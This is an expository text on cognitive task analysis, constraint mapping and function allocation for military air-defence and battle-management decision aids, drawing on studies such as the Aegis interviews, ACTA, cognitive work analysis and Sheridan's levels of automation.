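Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) used the Critical Decision Method to interview 31 experienced Aegis personnel for *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*. They obtained 14 incidents from real operations, containing 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about working out what was going on. The officers made all 103 either by matching features of the situation to something familiar or by building a story that explained the evidence.

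Klein thinks the captain of the Vincennes was probably building a story to explain the evidence. Besides the late take-off and the apparent military code, the aircraft was off the centre line of the air corridor and had ignored radio warnings. All of this made sense if the aircraft was a hostile fighter, but was hard to explain if it was a commercial airliner.

The Aegis officers generated 95% of their options by recognising a suitable response, and they compared several options in only 5% of their decisions about what to do. Ranked lists of options, such as Maven's list of weapons for a target, therefore support a comparison these officers seldom made. They might have gained more from help in judging whether a target was what it appeared to be.

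The study describes how officers decided but doesn't show that they decided well. People recalling an incident may also forget options they briefly considered. The study covers officers under time pressure, whereas planners with two days to prepare an attack may have good reason to compare alternatives.

Zachary, Ryder and Hicinbothom relied less on memory in *Cognitive Task Analysis and Modeling of Decision Making in Complex Environments*. For the Navy's research programme on tactical decisions under stress, they studied the anti-air warfare coordinator, who manages a ship's defence against aircraft and missiles. Recording on ships would have been too intrusive, so they filmed coordinators during parts of four three-week team-training classes in a high-fidelity simulator. The recordings captured the screens, the voice circuits and the person at the console.

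The trainees had to return to other duties before anyone could question them at length. A second group of experts, all experienced trainers, watched each recording twice and explained the decisions during the second viewing. From this material the researchers built a model with three parts:

- Ten tasks, such as evaluating a track, planning a response to a threat and managing fighter patrols.
- Six groups of knowledge that the coordinator keeps up to date, including the tactical picture, the status of threats and who is responsible for what in the team.
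- Nineteen events that bring new information to the coordinator's attention, such as a new radar track or an airliner leaving its usual corridor.

In the model, tasks compete for the coordinator's attention. A new track may start the "evaluate track" task, which stops when something more urgent happens and resumes if the track still matters. An aid that interrupts the coordinator for every new track would add to this competition, so its designers need to know which interruptions are worthwhile.

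Zachary and colleagues also found that the work depended on the team more than they had expected. Under the Navy's practice of "command by negation", a subordinate announces an intention and carries on unless a superior objects. The researchers recommended that an aid help the team share intentions and show operators when to notify a superior or ask permission. An analyst who had only listed each operator's information needs could easily have missed this dependence on the team.

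The model combines one group's actions with another group's explanations, which is a weakness because the trainers may have described what they themselves would have been thinking. The researchers had other experts check the model, but such checks can only show that it is plausible to people with similar training. They also estimated that adding enough detail to turn the paper model into software that could imitate a coordinator might double the work of analysis.

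The same programme led to a prototype aid for ships' commanders who face ambiguous situations and have little time to decide. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe it in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

Few projects can spend months on analysis. In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) developed a shorter procedure of three interviews for Navy course designers, who had little time and no research training.

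The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which need the most judgement, so the interviewer can concentrate on those.

The second, the knowledge audit, covers aspects of expertise such as noticing subtle cues, keeping the big picture in mind, spotting anomalies and improvising. For each one, the interviewer asks for a real example, the cues and strategies involved, and the reasons a novice would find it difficult. One optional question asks when the expert had to rely on experience to avoid being misled by the equipment. It is worth asking when specifying a decision aid, because the answers describe automation failures that operators have already learned to handle.

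In the third, the simulation interview, the expert works through a difficult scenario. At each major event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is happening, which cues suggest it, and what mistakes a novice would make. A paper scenario is enough if it is challenging. Giving several experts the same scenario shows where they disagree.

The analyst then combines the answers in a table like the one above. Militello and colleagues recommend interviewing three to five experts, and allowed three hours per session in their own trials. A study of that size therefore takes nine to fifteen hours of expert time, plus preparation and analysis. Militello and colleagues expected the results to be shallower than those of the Critical Decision Method.

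*A "Thin-Slicing" Approach to Understanding Cognitive Challenges in Complex Command and Control* (Drury and Darling, 2007) describes a trial of the procedure at the Predator Operations Center in Nevada, which coordinated drone missions around the clock. The researchers had three days and could take people off the operations floor only one at a time. They considered six methods and rejected the Critical Decision Method because a few interviews about unusual events would probably have missed much of the routine work.

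The researchers concentrated on the mission coordinators, who pass information between drone crews and the troops they support. Each had three computer displays and live video on the wall, and followed several chat conversations. Experienced coordinators listened to the crew's audio to judge how busy it was, but they could not hear the pilot's channel to the controller on the ground, so they sometimes heard silence and did not realise the pilot was busy. When following a vehicle, they considered the time of day, since a driver near prayer time might be heading for a mosque.

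The study identified three main difficulties: keeping track of changing information, anticipating what a target would do, and contacting the right person at the right time. A separate group of developers, who could not visit the centre, used the results to decide what to build. They gave coordinators a weather radar display because the interviews had shown that coordinators used weather updates to anticipate route changes and that one forecaster served every crew.

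Staff at the centre reviewed the findings, and nearly all their corrections concerned coordination, which the procedure does not specifically examine. Drury and Darling had added their own questions about it, but each interviewee described a slightly different flow of information. Direct observation showed how much time coordinators spent on the telephone and in chat. The study is good evidence that three days can produce a useful list of problems. It doesn't report whether the weather display improved any missions.

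### Goal-directed task analysis

In Mica Endsley's goal-directed task analysis, the analyst interviews experienced operators about their main goals and divides these into smaller ones. For each smaller goal, the analyst lists the decisions it requires and then the information each decision needs, at all three levels of situation awareness. Other operators check the result.

For the officer above, the goal might be to protect the airfield, with a subgoal of identifying approaching aircraft. To decide whether an aircraft is a threat, the officer needs to know its height, speed and IFF reply (perception), whether its path fits an airline route (understanding), and where it will be in three minutes (projection). The analyst asks what the operator ideally needs to know, even if the present equipment cannot supply it. The results are therefore useful for designing a new display, and the design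 is less likely to reproduce the old one.

Drury and Darling rejected the method because it takes more time with operators than the three-day study allowed. It best suits an aid that must support a whole job across many kinds of mission. But a list of information needs does not show how an expert recognises a suspicious climb, so critical incidents are a useful supplement for the hardest decisions.

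### How far to trust the answers

All these interviews depend on memory to some degree. Klein believes people can recall many details of a demanding incident with fair accuracy, but the Vincennes crew's memories of a descending aircraft, which was actually climbing, give reason for doubt. Analysts should check timelines against any available recordings. They can also play a recording back for the operator to explain, which interferes less with the work than asking the operator to think aloud while doing it.

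Hindsight is harder to remove. An officer who knows that the aircraft was an airliner may remember the evidence as pointing that way all along. An interviewer can stop the story at several points and ask the officer to imagine that the known outcome did not happen, then explain what else might have happened and why. Interviewing people about near misses, false alarms and successes should also help.

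It also matters whether two analysts would reach the same result. Robert Hoffman, Beth Crandall and Nigel Shadbolt, who published a paper on the Critical Decision Method in 1998, had noted that researchers paid little attention to how to verify elicited knowledge. Militello and colleagues cite that point. They tested their own procedure with 23 graduate students, 12 studying fire commanders and 11 studying naval electronic warfare. All the students attended a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis. Some students then spent six hours learning the three interviews, while the others devised their own questions.

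Reviewers classed 93% of the items in the trained students' tables as about thinking and judgement, and subject experts estimated that at least 90% of the content was knowledge that only experienced people would probably have. But there were few differences between the two groups. The groups were small, individual students varied widely, and the introduction had shown everyone the table they would fill in. Knowing what kind of information to look for may therefore matter more than following the three interviews exactly.

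An expert rated 92% of the trained students' learning objectives for firefighting as accurate, but only 54% of those for electronic warfare, where the students struggled with unfamiliar terms and acronyms. An analyst should learn the vocabulary of a command post before taking up its experts' time.

Comparing individual findings was even harder. One student might write "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke", and the researchers gave up trying to measure the overlap. They still concluded that the results "strongly suggest" the tools are reliable and valid. That conclusion is generous, because the procedure's developers ran the test themselves and most students did not produce identical lists.

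Experts also disagree. Two electronic warfare instructors, who had served on different types of ship and taught different courses, gave the same importance rating to only 34% of the changes that students proposed to a training manual. Such disagreement may mean that the job itself varies, in which case a decision aid based on one ship's experts could fail on another.

Some experts are almost impossible to reach. Miller (2003), in *Critiquing*, gives the example of the joint force air component commander, who directs the air forces in a campaign. The most dynamic command positions of this kind exist only during a conflict, when their holders are extremely busy, and the armed forces reassign senior officers quickly. Miller proposes showing experts a novice's work and asking them to criticise it. This resembles the mentoring that senior officers already do and avoids examining their own performance.

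In the trial, a newly commissioned lieutenant with no experience of intelligence work thought aloud while searching about 2,000 documents to explain the failure of a new European rocket in 1996. Six experienced intelligence analysts then went through a script of the lieutenant's work, along with the notes and documents, and commented on it. Miller considers the method promising for command and control, but six analysts' comments on a document search cannot show that it would capture how a commander runs an air campaign. Critics may also fail to mention skills that the novice's performance did not call for.

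Secrecy limits both access and publication. The published model by Zachary and colleagues leaves out details of the combat system's sensitive features. It may be enough to show how the work is organised, but a developer may need the exact speed or distance at which an officer becomes suspicious. A project therefore needs analysts and developers with the right clearances, or an unclassified scenario that calls for the same judgements.

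### Asking about a system that does not exist

Experts know their present equipment, but they have to guess about a future aid, which may itself change the job. Shadrick, Lussier and Hinkle (2005), in *Concept Development for Future Domains*, faced this problem when the US Army was planning a network of crewed and robotic vehicles. They quote a review of the 1991 Gulf War which found that commanders had used labour-saving equipment to demand more from its operators. An operator who correctly says that an aid would save time may therefore still misjudge the future workload.

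Shadrick and colleagues criticise the Army's two usual approaches. One is to let a strong thinker write a concept paper, which can be too general and may hide difficulties that would appear in practice. The other is to set up a replica of the new unit and run a large exercise. This is expensive, makes it hard to vary one thing at a time and allows too little repetition. They propose six phases instead:

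1. Identify the subject and the problem.
2. Review what people already know about it.
3. Narrow the problem and write a first scenario.
4. Question the experts.
5. Reduce the answers and build consensus.
6. Document the resulting concept.

The scenario gives experts something specific to respond to, which should work better than asking them for general predictions. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in a study of existing work, because none of them has used the system.

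AI aids make the problem worse. According to *Fighting with Data* (2026), AI-enabled command systems shift people from assembling the picture to interpreting it, judging risks and deciding how to act. The officer in the invented interview learned to trust a climb by watching individual radar sweeps. A successor who sees only a finished assessment may never acquire that skill, and today's expert may not know how to tell when such an assessment is wrong.

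Interviewers can include mock-ups of the aid's output, some of them wrong, in a simulation interview and ask experts what they would check. This can reveal missing information before anyone writes the software, but learning how the same experts will behave after the aid has been right for six months requires longer tests with a working version.

### Using AI in the interviews

In 1997 Militello and colleagues asked whether software could take over parts of cognitive task analysis, and whether experts could analyse their own work without an interviewer. Language models now make both practical to try. A model can prepare questions from a manual, transcribe an interview, suggest follow-up questions and draft the rows of a table. If analysis time is the main constraint, this help might let a project interview more people.

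Follow-up questions are a hard test for such a tool. Militello and colleagues found that no rigid set of rules was enough for an interviewer, who has to recognise whether an answer contains a real cue or strategy and decide how far to pursue it. A model that moves to the next question after an operator says "I just had a feeling" would miss the cues and strategies the interview was meant to find. Developers could repeat the student experiment with an AI interviewer in one group and a trained person in the other, and have experts rate the results without knowing which group produced them.

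Language models are also trained on a great deal of published material, but the nurses' most valuable cues were missing from the literature. A model summarising their interviews might therefore leave out an odd remark about one baby and add a standard symptom that nobody had mentioned. The resulting table would look complete, so a reviewer could easily approve it. The analyst can guard against this by requiring a transcript passage for every cue and asking the interviewee to check each row.

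The same risk makes it unwise to replace scarce experts with a model playing an air defence officer. The model's answers may help an analyst rehearse an interview or find gaps in a question list, but they are not evidence of what officers on a particular ship or battery do. An AI interviewer that receives only speech would also have missed the Predator coordinators' constant switching between telephone, chat and video, which the researchers learned about by sitting in the room. If real transcripts are classified, the model has to run on a network cleared to hold them.

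## Mapping the limits set by time, rules, authority and equipment

Interviews and observation show how skilled people work with their current equipment and rules. A new aid changes the equipment, so some of the recorded habits will disappear. Some constraints stay the same whatever the crew does, such as how fast the aircraft is flying and who may order a shot. Cognitive work analysis maps these constraints, which limit every possible way of doing the work.

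Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, use a house to explain the difference. Someone who watches the residents will probably report that they come in through the front door, and may never see what they do when they forget their keys. A plan of the walls, doors and windows shows every way in, including the window a locked-out resident would use.

In the case of the unidentified aircraft, a description of current practice would include the officer's telephone call to the civil controllers. The constraint is that someone has to find out which airliners are late before the aircraft comes too close. The call is one way to do that, but a live feed of departures could also work.

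Some designers start instead from their own idea of how the work should go. Chalmers, Burns and Bryant (2001), in *A work domain analysis of shipboard Command and Control*, say that technology-driven projects have generally done this. Such projects tend to produce software that works mostly by itself under an operator's supervision. Chalmers and colleagues are not surprised when this software has unexpected bad effects in complex work.

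### From purposes to equipment

The method comes from Jens Rasmussen's group at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, which worked on nuclear safety in the 1960s. The group found that accidents happened even with extremely reliable hardware, so it reviewed 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011) reports that human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents and arose in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. In nearly all of them, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. Although nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen event, designers can show people what the system is for and what it can still do.

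Work domain analysis, the first of the method's five phases, maps these limits with an abstraction hierarchy. The example below is for an invented air defence post.

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Stop attacks on the airfield; keep friendly and civilian aircraft safe |
| Values | Attackers that get through; friendly or civilian aircraft fired on; missiles left for the next raid |
| Functions | Identify aircraft; warn them; engage attackers |
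| Processes | Radar tracking; IFF queries; radio calls; comparison with flight plans; missile guidance |
| Objects | Radar, IFF equipment, radios, flight-plan feed, launchers |

The entries above any given entry show why it is needed, and those below show how it is done. The post identifies aircraft so that it can stop attackers without firing on airliners, and it does so by tracking, querying, calling and comparing. If the IFF equipment breaks, the analyst crosses it out and sees that three other processes are still available for identification. If an analyst had crossed out the equipment missing from the Patriot battery before it shot down the Tornado, they would have seen how heavily identification depended on the software's interpretation of the flight path.

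Chalmers and colleagues had to adapt the hierarchy for the Canadian Navy's Halifax-class frigates. A power station has one clear purpose and an obvious boundary, but a frigate has many kinds of mission, and its crew must deal with other ships, aircraft and missiles. They therefore modelled the frigate, the natural environment and an unspecified outside party, which could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The model includes the outside party's purposes, which sensors cannot detect directly.

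### From activities to people

The second phase, control task analysis, covers what has to be done and when. Analysts often record it in a grid of activities against situations. For the same invented post, it might look like this:

| Activity | Routine watch | Missile raid | Headquarters link lost | Change of watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a track | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Challenge an aircraft by radio | Usual | Possible | Usual | Possible |
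| Compare a track with flight plans | Usual | Possible | Only with the last copy received | Possible |
| Ask headquarters for permission | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Pass on equipment faults | Possible | Possible | Possible | Usual |

Identification appears in every column, so an aid that helps with it will be useful most often. Where an entry says "impossible", someone must decide before the link fails who may then give permission. The last column is easy to forget because it describes a post that is not under attack. According to press accounts, the new watch on the USS Gettysburg did not know that the IFF system was faulty.

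A second tool, the decision ladder, breaks a single activity into steps. The steps lead up from an alert, through gathering information and judging the situation, to choosing a goal, then down through planning to action. Experienced operators often skip steps, so an aid that forces them through every one will slow them down.

Strategies analysis, the third phase, records the different ways people can carry out an activity. Lamoureux and Colbert (2014), in *Requirements for VICTORIA Class Fire Control System*, studied operators who manage contacts on Canadian submarines. Operators from one naval trade had learned from the start of their careers to build the tactical picture, and did much of it in their heads. Those from another trade came to the job abruptly and relied on other displays in the control room. A designer who had interviewed only the first group might have removed displays that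 the second group needed.

In the fourth phase, analysts consider several ways of dividing the work, using criteria such as skill, access to information, workload, the need to limit communication, safety and regulations. Naikar cites a study of US aircraft carriers, whose formal organisation is a strict hierarchy. During complex operations, junior people made critical decisions without approval from above, and the arrangement changed with circumstances. An aid that sends every recommendation up the formal chain could block this way of working.

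Worker competencies analysis, the last phase, compares the work with what people can perceive and think about. It uses Rasmussen's distinction between skilled action (steering a car), following a rule (stopping at a red light) and reasoning from knowledge (estimating the travel time to an unfamiliar town). Skilled action and rule-following take less effort, so designers try to let operators handle familiar cases in those ways, while still displaying the information they need to reason about new ones.

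### The Australian early warning aircraft

In the best-documented military case, Australia was buying an airborne early warning and control aircraft, which carries a radar and a crew who watch the sky and direct fighters. Naikar and colleagues report that researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation used cognitive work analysis to compare competing design proposals and then to design the crew. The aircraft existed only as a concept, with no crew to observe and no similar aircraft to learn from, so methods that start from existing work were of little use.

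The researchers looked for a team design that could divide the work in several ways. In one version, six of the seven crew members have more than one role. A deputy shields the mission commander from administrative work when the load is heavy. At other times the deputy can take on surveillance or fighter control, or serve as a spare so the others can rest longer. The Royal Australian Air Force adopted the design. The Defence Department also changed the aircraft's technical specifications to suit the team, at no cost to the government because the department had not yet signed the contract.

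Naikar judged the work's usefulness by its impact, meaning whether it influenced the project, and its uniqueness, meaning whether it contributed something that standard techniques could not. It passed both tests, and experts on the aircraft preferred the team design to the others they had considered. But Naikar states that there is no empirical evidence that the design was effective, or better than one produced by another method. The project had no simulator to test it in, and even after delivery it would have been hard to separate the effect of the team design from that of the displays.

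The change to the specifications is solid evidence that the analysis came early enough to matter, which is rare for advice about operators. The evidence on the quality of the team design is much weaker, since it consists of expert opinion collected by people who had done the analysis. The Defence Department seems to have agreed, because it planned how to manage the risk that the design would prove unsuitable.

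### Constraints on an aid in a command post

Chalmers and colleagues separate "hard" constraints, such as an aircraft's speed, which nobody can break, from "soft" ones, such as a rule of engagement, which people can break but probably should not. A programmer can easily write both as the same kind of condition. An aid that treats a rule of engagement as unbreakable may give no help to a crew acting in self-defence, while one that treats it as a preference may recommend an unlawful shot.

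Analysts find these constraints in different sources. On the frigate project, researchers identified purposes mostly from high-level design documents, planners and the command team. They identified equipment capabilities from technical documents and observation, and soft constraints from doctrine, history and policy staff. They also spent three days at sea to find constraints that would not appear in interviews or a simulator. The table applies the same approach to an AI aid.

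| Constraint | How to find it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Sensor and weapon data; timed runs in a simulator | A number of seconds for each step |
| Rules of engagement | The rules in force; legal advisers; cases that crews found ambiguous | Conditions for each action, including self-defence, and who can change them |
| Authority | Written delegations; asking each post whom it calls and what it does if nobody answers | A list of actions, with the post that may approve each and its deputy |
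| Lost communications | Link logs; exercises with links cut | What the aid must still do, and must stop doing, when each link fails |
| Stale or classified data | Tracing each item from sensor to screen; security officers | The maximum age of each item and who may see it |
| Enemy deception | Intelligence staff; a team that plays the enemy | Which inputs an enemy could fake, and which others can confirm them |
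| Shift length | Rosters; watching the last hours of a shift and the handover | The longest shift, and how well operators must still catch errors at its end |

The entries should be precise enough to test. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020) describes two common forms. A requirement states what the system "shall" do, while a user story states what a person in a given role wants and why. Requirements suit constraints better because a tester can check whether the system meets them. An invented example is "The aid shall show the age of any track position more than five seconds old." The age matters because an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will be 3.75 km from a position recorded fifteen seconds earlier.

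Operator review can fail as a safeguard when the aid uses classified data. If the aid labels an aircraft hostile because of an intelligence report the operator is not cleared to read, the operator cannot check the label. The specification might require the aid to indicate that it used a hidden source and to show the label it would have given without that source.

Communications may fail when the decision aid is most needed. *Distributed Battle Management* describes a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for situations in which US forces may lose the links they need to coordinate and share an understanding of the situation. It proposes putting decision aids aboard each aircraft. The aids can then keep running without those links, but two aircraft that have lost contact may hold different data and receive conflicting advice. The specification should therefore also cover what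 happens when they reconnect.

Deception differs from the other constraints because the enemy can learn. The officer in the invented interview trusted a steady climb along an airline route. If an attacker discovers that an aid relies on the same cue, the attacker can fly that route to get close. An analyst can ask officers how they would disguise an attacking aircraft as the late airliner, and should ask again after the enemy has had time to study the aid.

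### A time budget

In this invented example, radar detects an aircraft 60 km away, flying straight towards the post at 250 metres per second. The crew must decide what to do before it is 20 km away. That gives them 160 seconds, the time the aircraft takes to fly 40 km.

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 160 |
| Software forms a steady track | 20 | 140 |
| Crew challenges the aircraft by radio | 60 | 80 |
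| Aid produces an answer | 10 | 70 |
| Operator checks the answer | 30 | 40 |

The crew has 40 seconds in which to weigh the answer, get permission and settle on an action. If the steps happen one after another, several plausible designs will not fit:

- An assistant that searches intelligence reports for 60 seconds. With the check, it needs 90 seconds when only 80 are available.
- An aid that offers three possible identities, each needing its own 30-second check. That takes 100 seconds.
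- A procedure in which the operator rings the civil controllers after seeing the aid's answer, if they take 50 seconds to pick up.
- A rule that sends each recommendation to a headquarters that needs 45 seconds to reply.

Overlapping the steps can make some of them fit in the time available. If one person makes the radio calls while another runs and checks the aid, the crew still has 80 seconds when the calls end. But this requires a second trained person, and the aid's output will not yet reflect any reply from the aircraft. The civil controllers' telephone call could also start as soon as there is a track.

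Dropping the operator's check would free 30 seconds without requiring more staff or equipment. The time budget counts only seconds, so it cannot be used to judge whether dropping the check is acceptable. The hierarchy also lists the number of friendly and civilian aircraft fired on, which unchecked labels could increase.

Typical times are also too optimistic for this purpose. If one check in ten takes 60 seconds, only 10 seconds remain in those cases, which are probably the ambiguous ones. A faster aircraft, at 400 metres per second, would cut the total to 100 seconds and leave 20 after the radio challenges, too few for the aid and a full check. One that flew low and first appeared at 40 km would leave no time. Each column of the activity grid therefore needs its own budget. Feigh and Pritchett, who worked on airline operations, note that time limits strongly affect how people make decisions,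 so one form of support would not suit many situations. Here the aid might give its full reasons when there are minutes to spare, and otherwise show only the two or three most useful facts.

### The Air Force's breakdown of battle management

The US Air Force has made a map of this kind for a much larger area of work, battle management, which means directing forces during a fight. People had long regarded battle management decisions as hard to define and dependent on human expertise and intuition. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* says the service's "transformational model" is meant to solve this problem. A team working on the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's effort to modernise command and control, spent a year and a half building the model, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and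 electronics.

The model divides battle management into 13 subfunctions, and a related model made with the Navy divides planning into 12. In the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024), an official explains that the breakdown extends to the information one command post must exchange with another, whatever aircraft or equipment they use. The breakdown therefore separates what the work requires from how it is currently done.

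The Air Force intends to use the model to evaluate industry's products. Buyers can ask which subfunction a product supports and what information it needs, which gives them a firmer basis for judgment than a demonstration. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the team also helped run the 2025 DASH wargames, which tried out AI for battle management.

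Dividing the work into functions risks overcommitting the operator's time. Three companies could each build an aid for one subfunction and reasonably assume that the operator has 30 seconds to check its output. Under the time budget above, the three checks would take 90 seconds when only 80 are available. Somebody has to be responsible for the total time and decide which rules and values apply across the functions.

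### Slow to do and hard to turn into designs

Dominguez and colleagues estimate that analysing a complex area of work takes several researchers three months to a year. They add that the work needs considerable expertise, that analysts seldom use all five phases together, and that the method does not include a way of collecting data. Naikar and colleagues, who use the method themselves, similarly found that it was mostly limited to people who had helped develop it or had trained with experts, and that even they found it slow. They responded with a nine-step procedure that starts by fixing the purpose and boundaries of the analysis.

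The submarine study is a better answer because it was quick. Lamoureux and Colbert wanted to know how best to use about 10% more screen area on new consoles. They interviewed a total of nine experts in two sessions, ten days apart, and used software to organise the results. To find priorities, they identified the entries in the hierarchy with the most links and the activities that occurred in the most situations.

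They produced 30 requirements that did not impose a particular design. Some came from small signs of trouble. Operators jotted spoken reports on paper until they had time to type them in, so one requirement was to eliminate the need for these notes. Operators had also written a letter-to-number code on the console in grease pencil, because people discussed contacts by letter and the system accepted only numbers. The new system therefore had to accept both.

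Because the study was done quickly, it covered only one of three consoles, and there was no time to find out how experts read the main plot. It also leaned towards the current operators' tasks and workflow, which is the bias that cognitive work analysis is supposed to avoid. Quick studies may be especially prone to this bias because complaints about the present equipment are the easiest thing to collect in a short interview.

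Turning the analysis into a design is harder. Chalmers and colleagues derived 132 design requirements from their year's work, among them the frigate's stores of energy and resources and the probable intent of a contact. The frigate's sensors already supplied most of the basic data, but nothing supplied the higher-level information. A designer can see from such a list what is missing, but not how to calculate a contact's intent or where to put it on a screen. Chalmers and colleagues acknowledged that linking the models to concrete designs was still a research problem. They also cited the engineer Morten Lind's objection that there was no set process for building or validating such a model.

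Supporters point to ecological interface design, which turns the abstraction hierarchy into a display. In the controlled experiments that Naikar reviews, people generally did better with these displays than with existing ones on complex or unusual tasks, and no worse on simple ones. Part of the benefit remained when both displays used only text and numbers, so it came partly from the information itself. Most of this evidence is from industrial process control, with only one or two experiments for each other kind of system, including military command. A good display can also fail with the wrong team, and to address this, Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, have since proposed a way of designing all the parts of a system together.

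*Selecting Measures to Evaluate Complex Sociotechnical Systems* (Crone, 2013) directly compared constraint-based and task-based ways of choosing what to measure in a test. Crews flew missions in a Black Hawk helicopter simulator with and without a change to the radar warning receiver, and Crone checked which of 67 measures detected the change. The two methods did not differ significantly for a current system (p = 0.07) or a future one (p = 0.88). The second result is more awkward for supporters of constraint-based analysis, who regard it as uniquely suited to future systems.

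The experiments were too small to prove the methods equal. Each used a single crew of two, and the constraint-based method included only two of the five phases. The experiments also tested the methods for choosing measures, not for designing an aid. The case for mapping constraints in design still rests mainly on the display experiments and on projects like the Australian one, where there was no existing work to describe.

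## Deciding what the aid does and what the operator does

Interviews can show that an officer needs to see a climb, and a time budget can show how many seconds the officer has to see it, but neither settles how to divide the work between the officer and the aid. Three different aids would meet the invented officer's need: one that draws the recent heights beside the label, one that announces "climbing, probably the late airliner", and one that relabels the track without the officer's confirmation. Choosing among them is function allocation, deciding which parts of a task the person does, which the machine does and which they share. The result should be a statement of the aid's role precise enough for a tester to check whether the aid keeps to it.

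### Lists of what people and machines do better

In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts published a report on air traffic control that compared people with machines. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing several things at once. A designer using "Fitts's list" gives each task to whichever does it better. For the unidentified aircraft, software would compute its speed and a person would judge whether it was flying like an airliner.

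The list is a reasonable first draft, but part of it is out of date. Computer-vision models now recognise patterns, and language models retrieve facts from more documents than any analyst could read. Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963. Once a designer can describe a human task precisely enough to compare how people and machines perform it, someone can usually build a machine to do it, so the comparison tends to leave people with whatever nobody has managed to automate. Jordan thought that people and machines complement each other and that designers should ask how they work together.

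Giving each side its best tasks also does not guarantee that the two will work well together. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better one alone, combinations did worse where the AI outperformed the people and better where it did not. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That goes too far, because a combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than the person alone.

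### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer division in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the version of their scale that became standard, the computer does one of the following:

1. Gives no help.
2. Offers a complete set of options.
3. Narrows the options to a few.
4. Suggests one.
5. Carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
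6. Allows the person a limited time to veto it, then carries it out.
7. Carries it out and then informs the person.
8. Carries it out and informs the person only if asked.
9. Carries it out and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Maven's ranked list of weapons is close to level 3. Patriot is close to level 5 in semi-automatic mode and level 6 in automatic mode. But the scale mostly describes deciding and acting, and much of the work on an unidentified aircraft comes earlier. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages that a designer can automate to different extents. The examples here are for the invented air defence post.

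| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The operator points the IFF equipment by hand | The equipment follows the selected track |
| Information analysis | The operator compares successive heights | The aid draws the trend and projects the aircraft's position |
| Decision selection | The aid lists the possible labels | The aid picks one |
| Action implementation | The operator reports the label by voice | The aid sends it to every linked post |

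Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each automation choice first by its effects on the operator, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be. They accepted a high level of automation for information acquisition and analysis if it was reliable, but were more cautious about automating decisions with serious consequences. Some later experiments on automation failures support that caution.

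The interviews with Aegis officers, who seldom compared options, also favour putting an aid's effort into acquisition and analysis.

The boundary between analysis and decision is less clear in a command post than in the model. The rules of engagement attach permissions to the label "hostile", so whoever assigns it as a result of analysis also makes part of the decision to shoot. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues more generally that such aids "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and that policymakers have neglected them because they wrongly assume that software which only recommends leaves human judgement intact.

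### Consent and exception

At level 5 on Sheridan's scale, the machine waits for the operator's approval before acting, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Charles Billings, who studied airliner cockpits for NASA, called these management by consent and management by exception.

Public statements often leave unclear whether a machine acts unless a person halts it or needs a person's instruction to act. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as writing that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That description could fit either a person with six seconds to veto a launch or one who has to authorise it. Wilson and colleagues have the same complaint about the phrase "human in the loop".

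Requiring consent keeps the operator involved, but it takes time. In the time budget for an aircraft detected 60 km away, 130 of the 160 seconds remain after the software forms a track and the aid produces an answer. That is enough for four 30-second checks if the operator does nothing else. If five aircraft appear together, the post needs a second operator, a quicker check or a different arrangement for some of the tracks. Consent also fails when approval becomes a habit. Some of the Patriot crews in 2003 were in semi-automatic mode and confirmed the wrong target.

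Under management by exception, the aid acts unless the operator vetoes the action. This is faster than waiting for the operator's consent, so it suits defense against ballistic missiles. It fails when the operator is busy, is looking at another screen or has lost the link to the battery. The Navy's command by negation is similar, but the subordinate is a person who can hear doubt in a superior's voice and ask about it.

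A designer can make this choice separately for each function but should consider the functions together. Suppose a post requires an operator's consent to fire but lets the aid change labels unless an operator objects. A busy operator could miss a change from unknown to hostile, then consent to an engagement that looks correct because of the new label, which nobody approved.

### The objections to levels

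In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, since it performs some functions under close human control while others are delegated. The Board proposed that designers instead decide explicitly which cognitive tasks to give to people and which to the computer at each phase of a mission and at each echelon, from the vehicle operator to the commander, and record what they give up with each choice.

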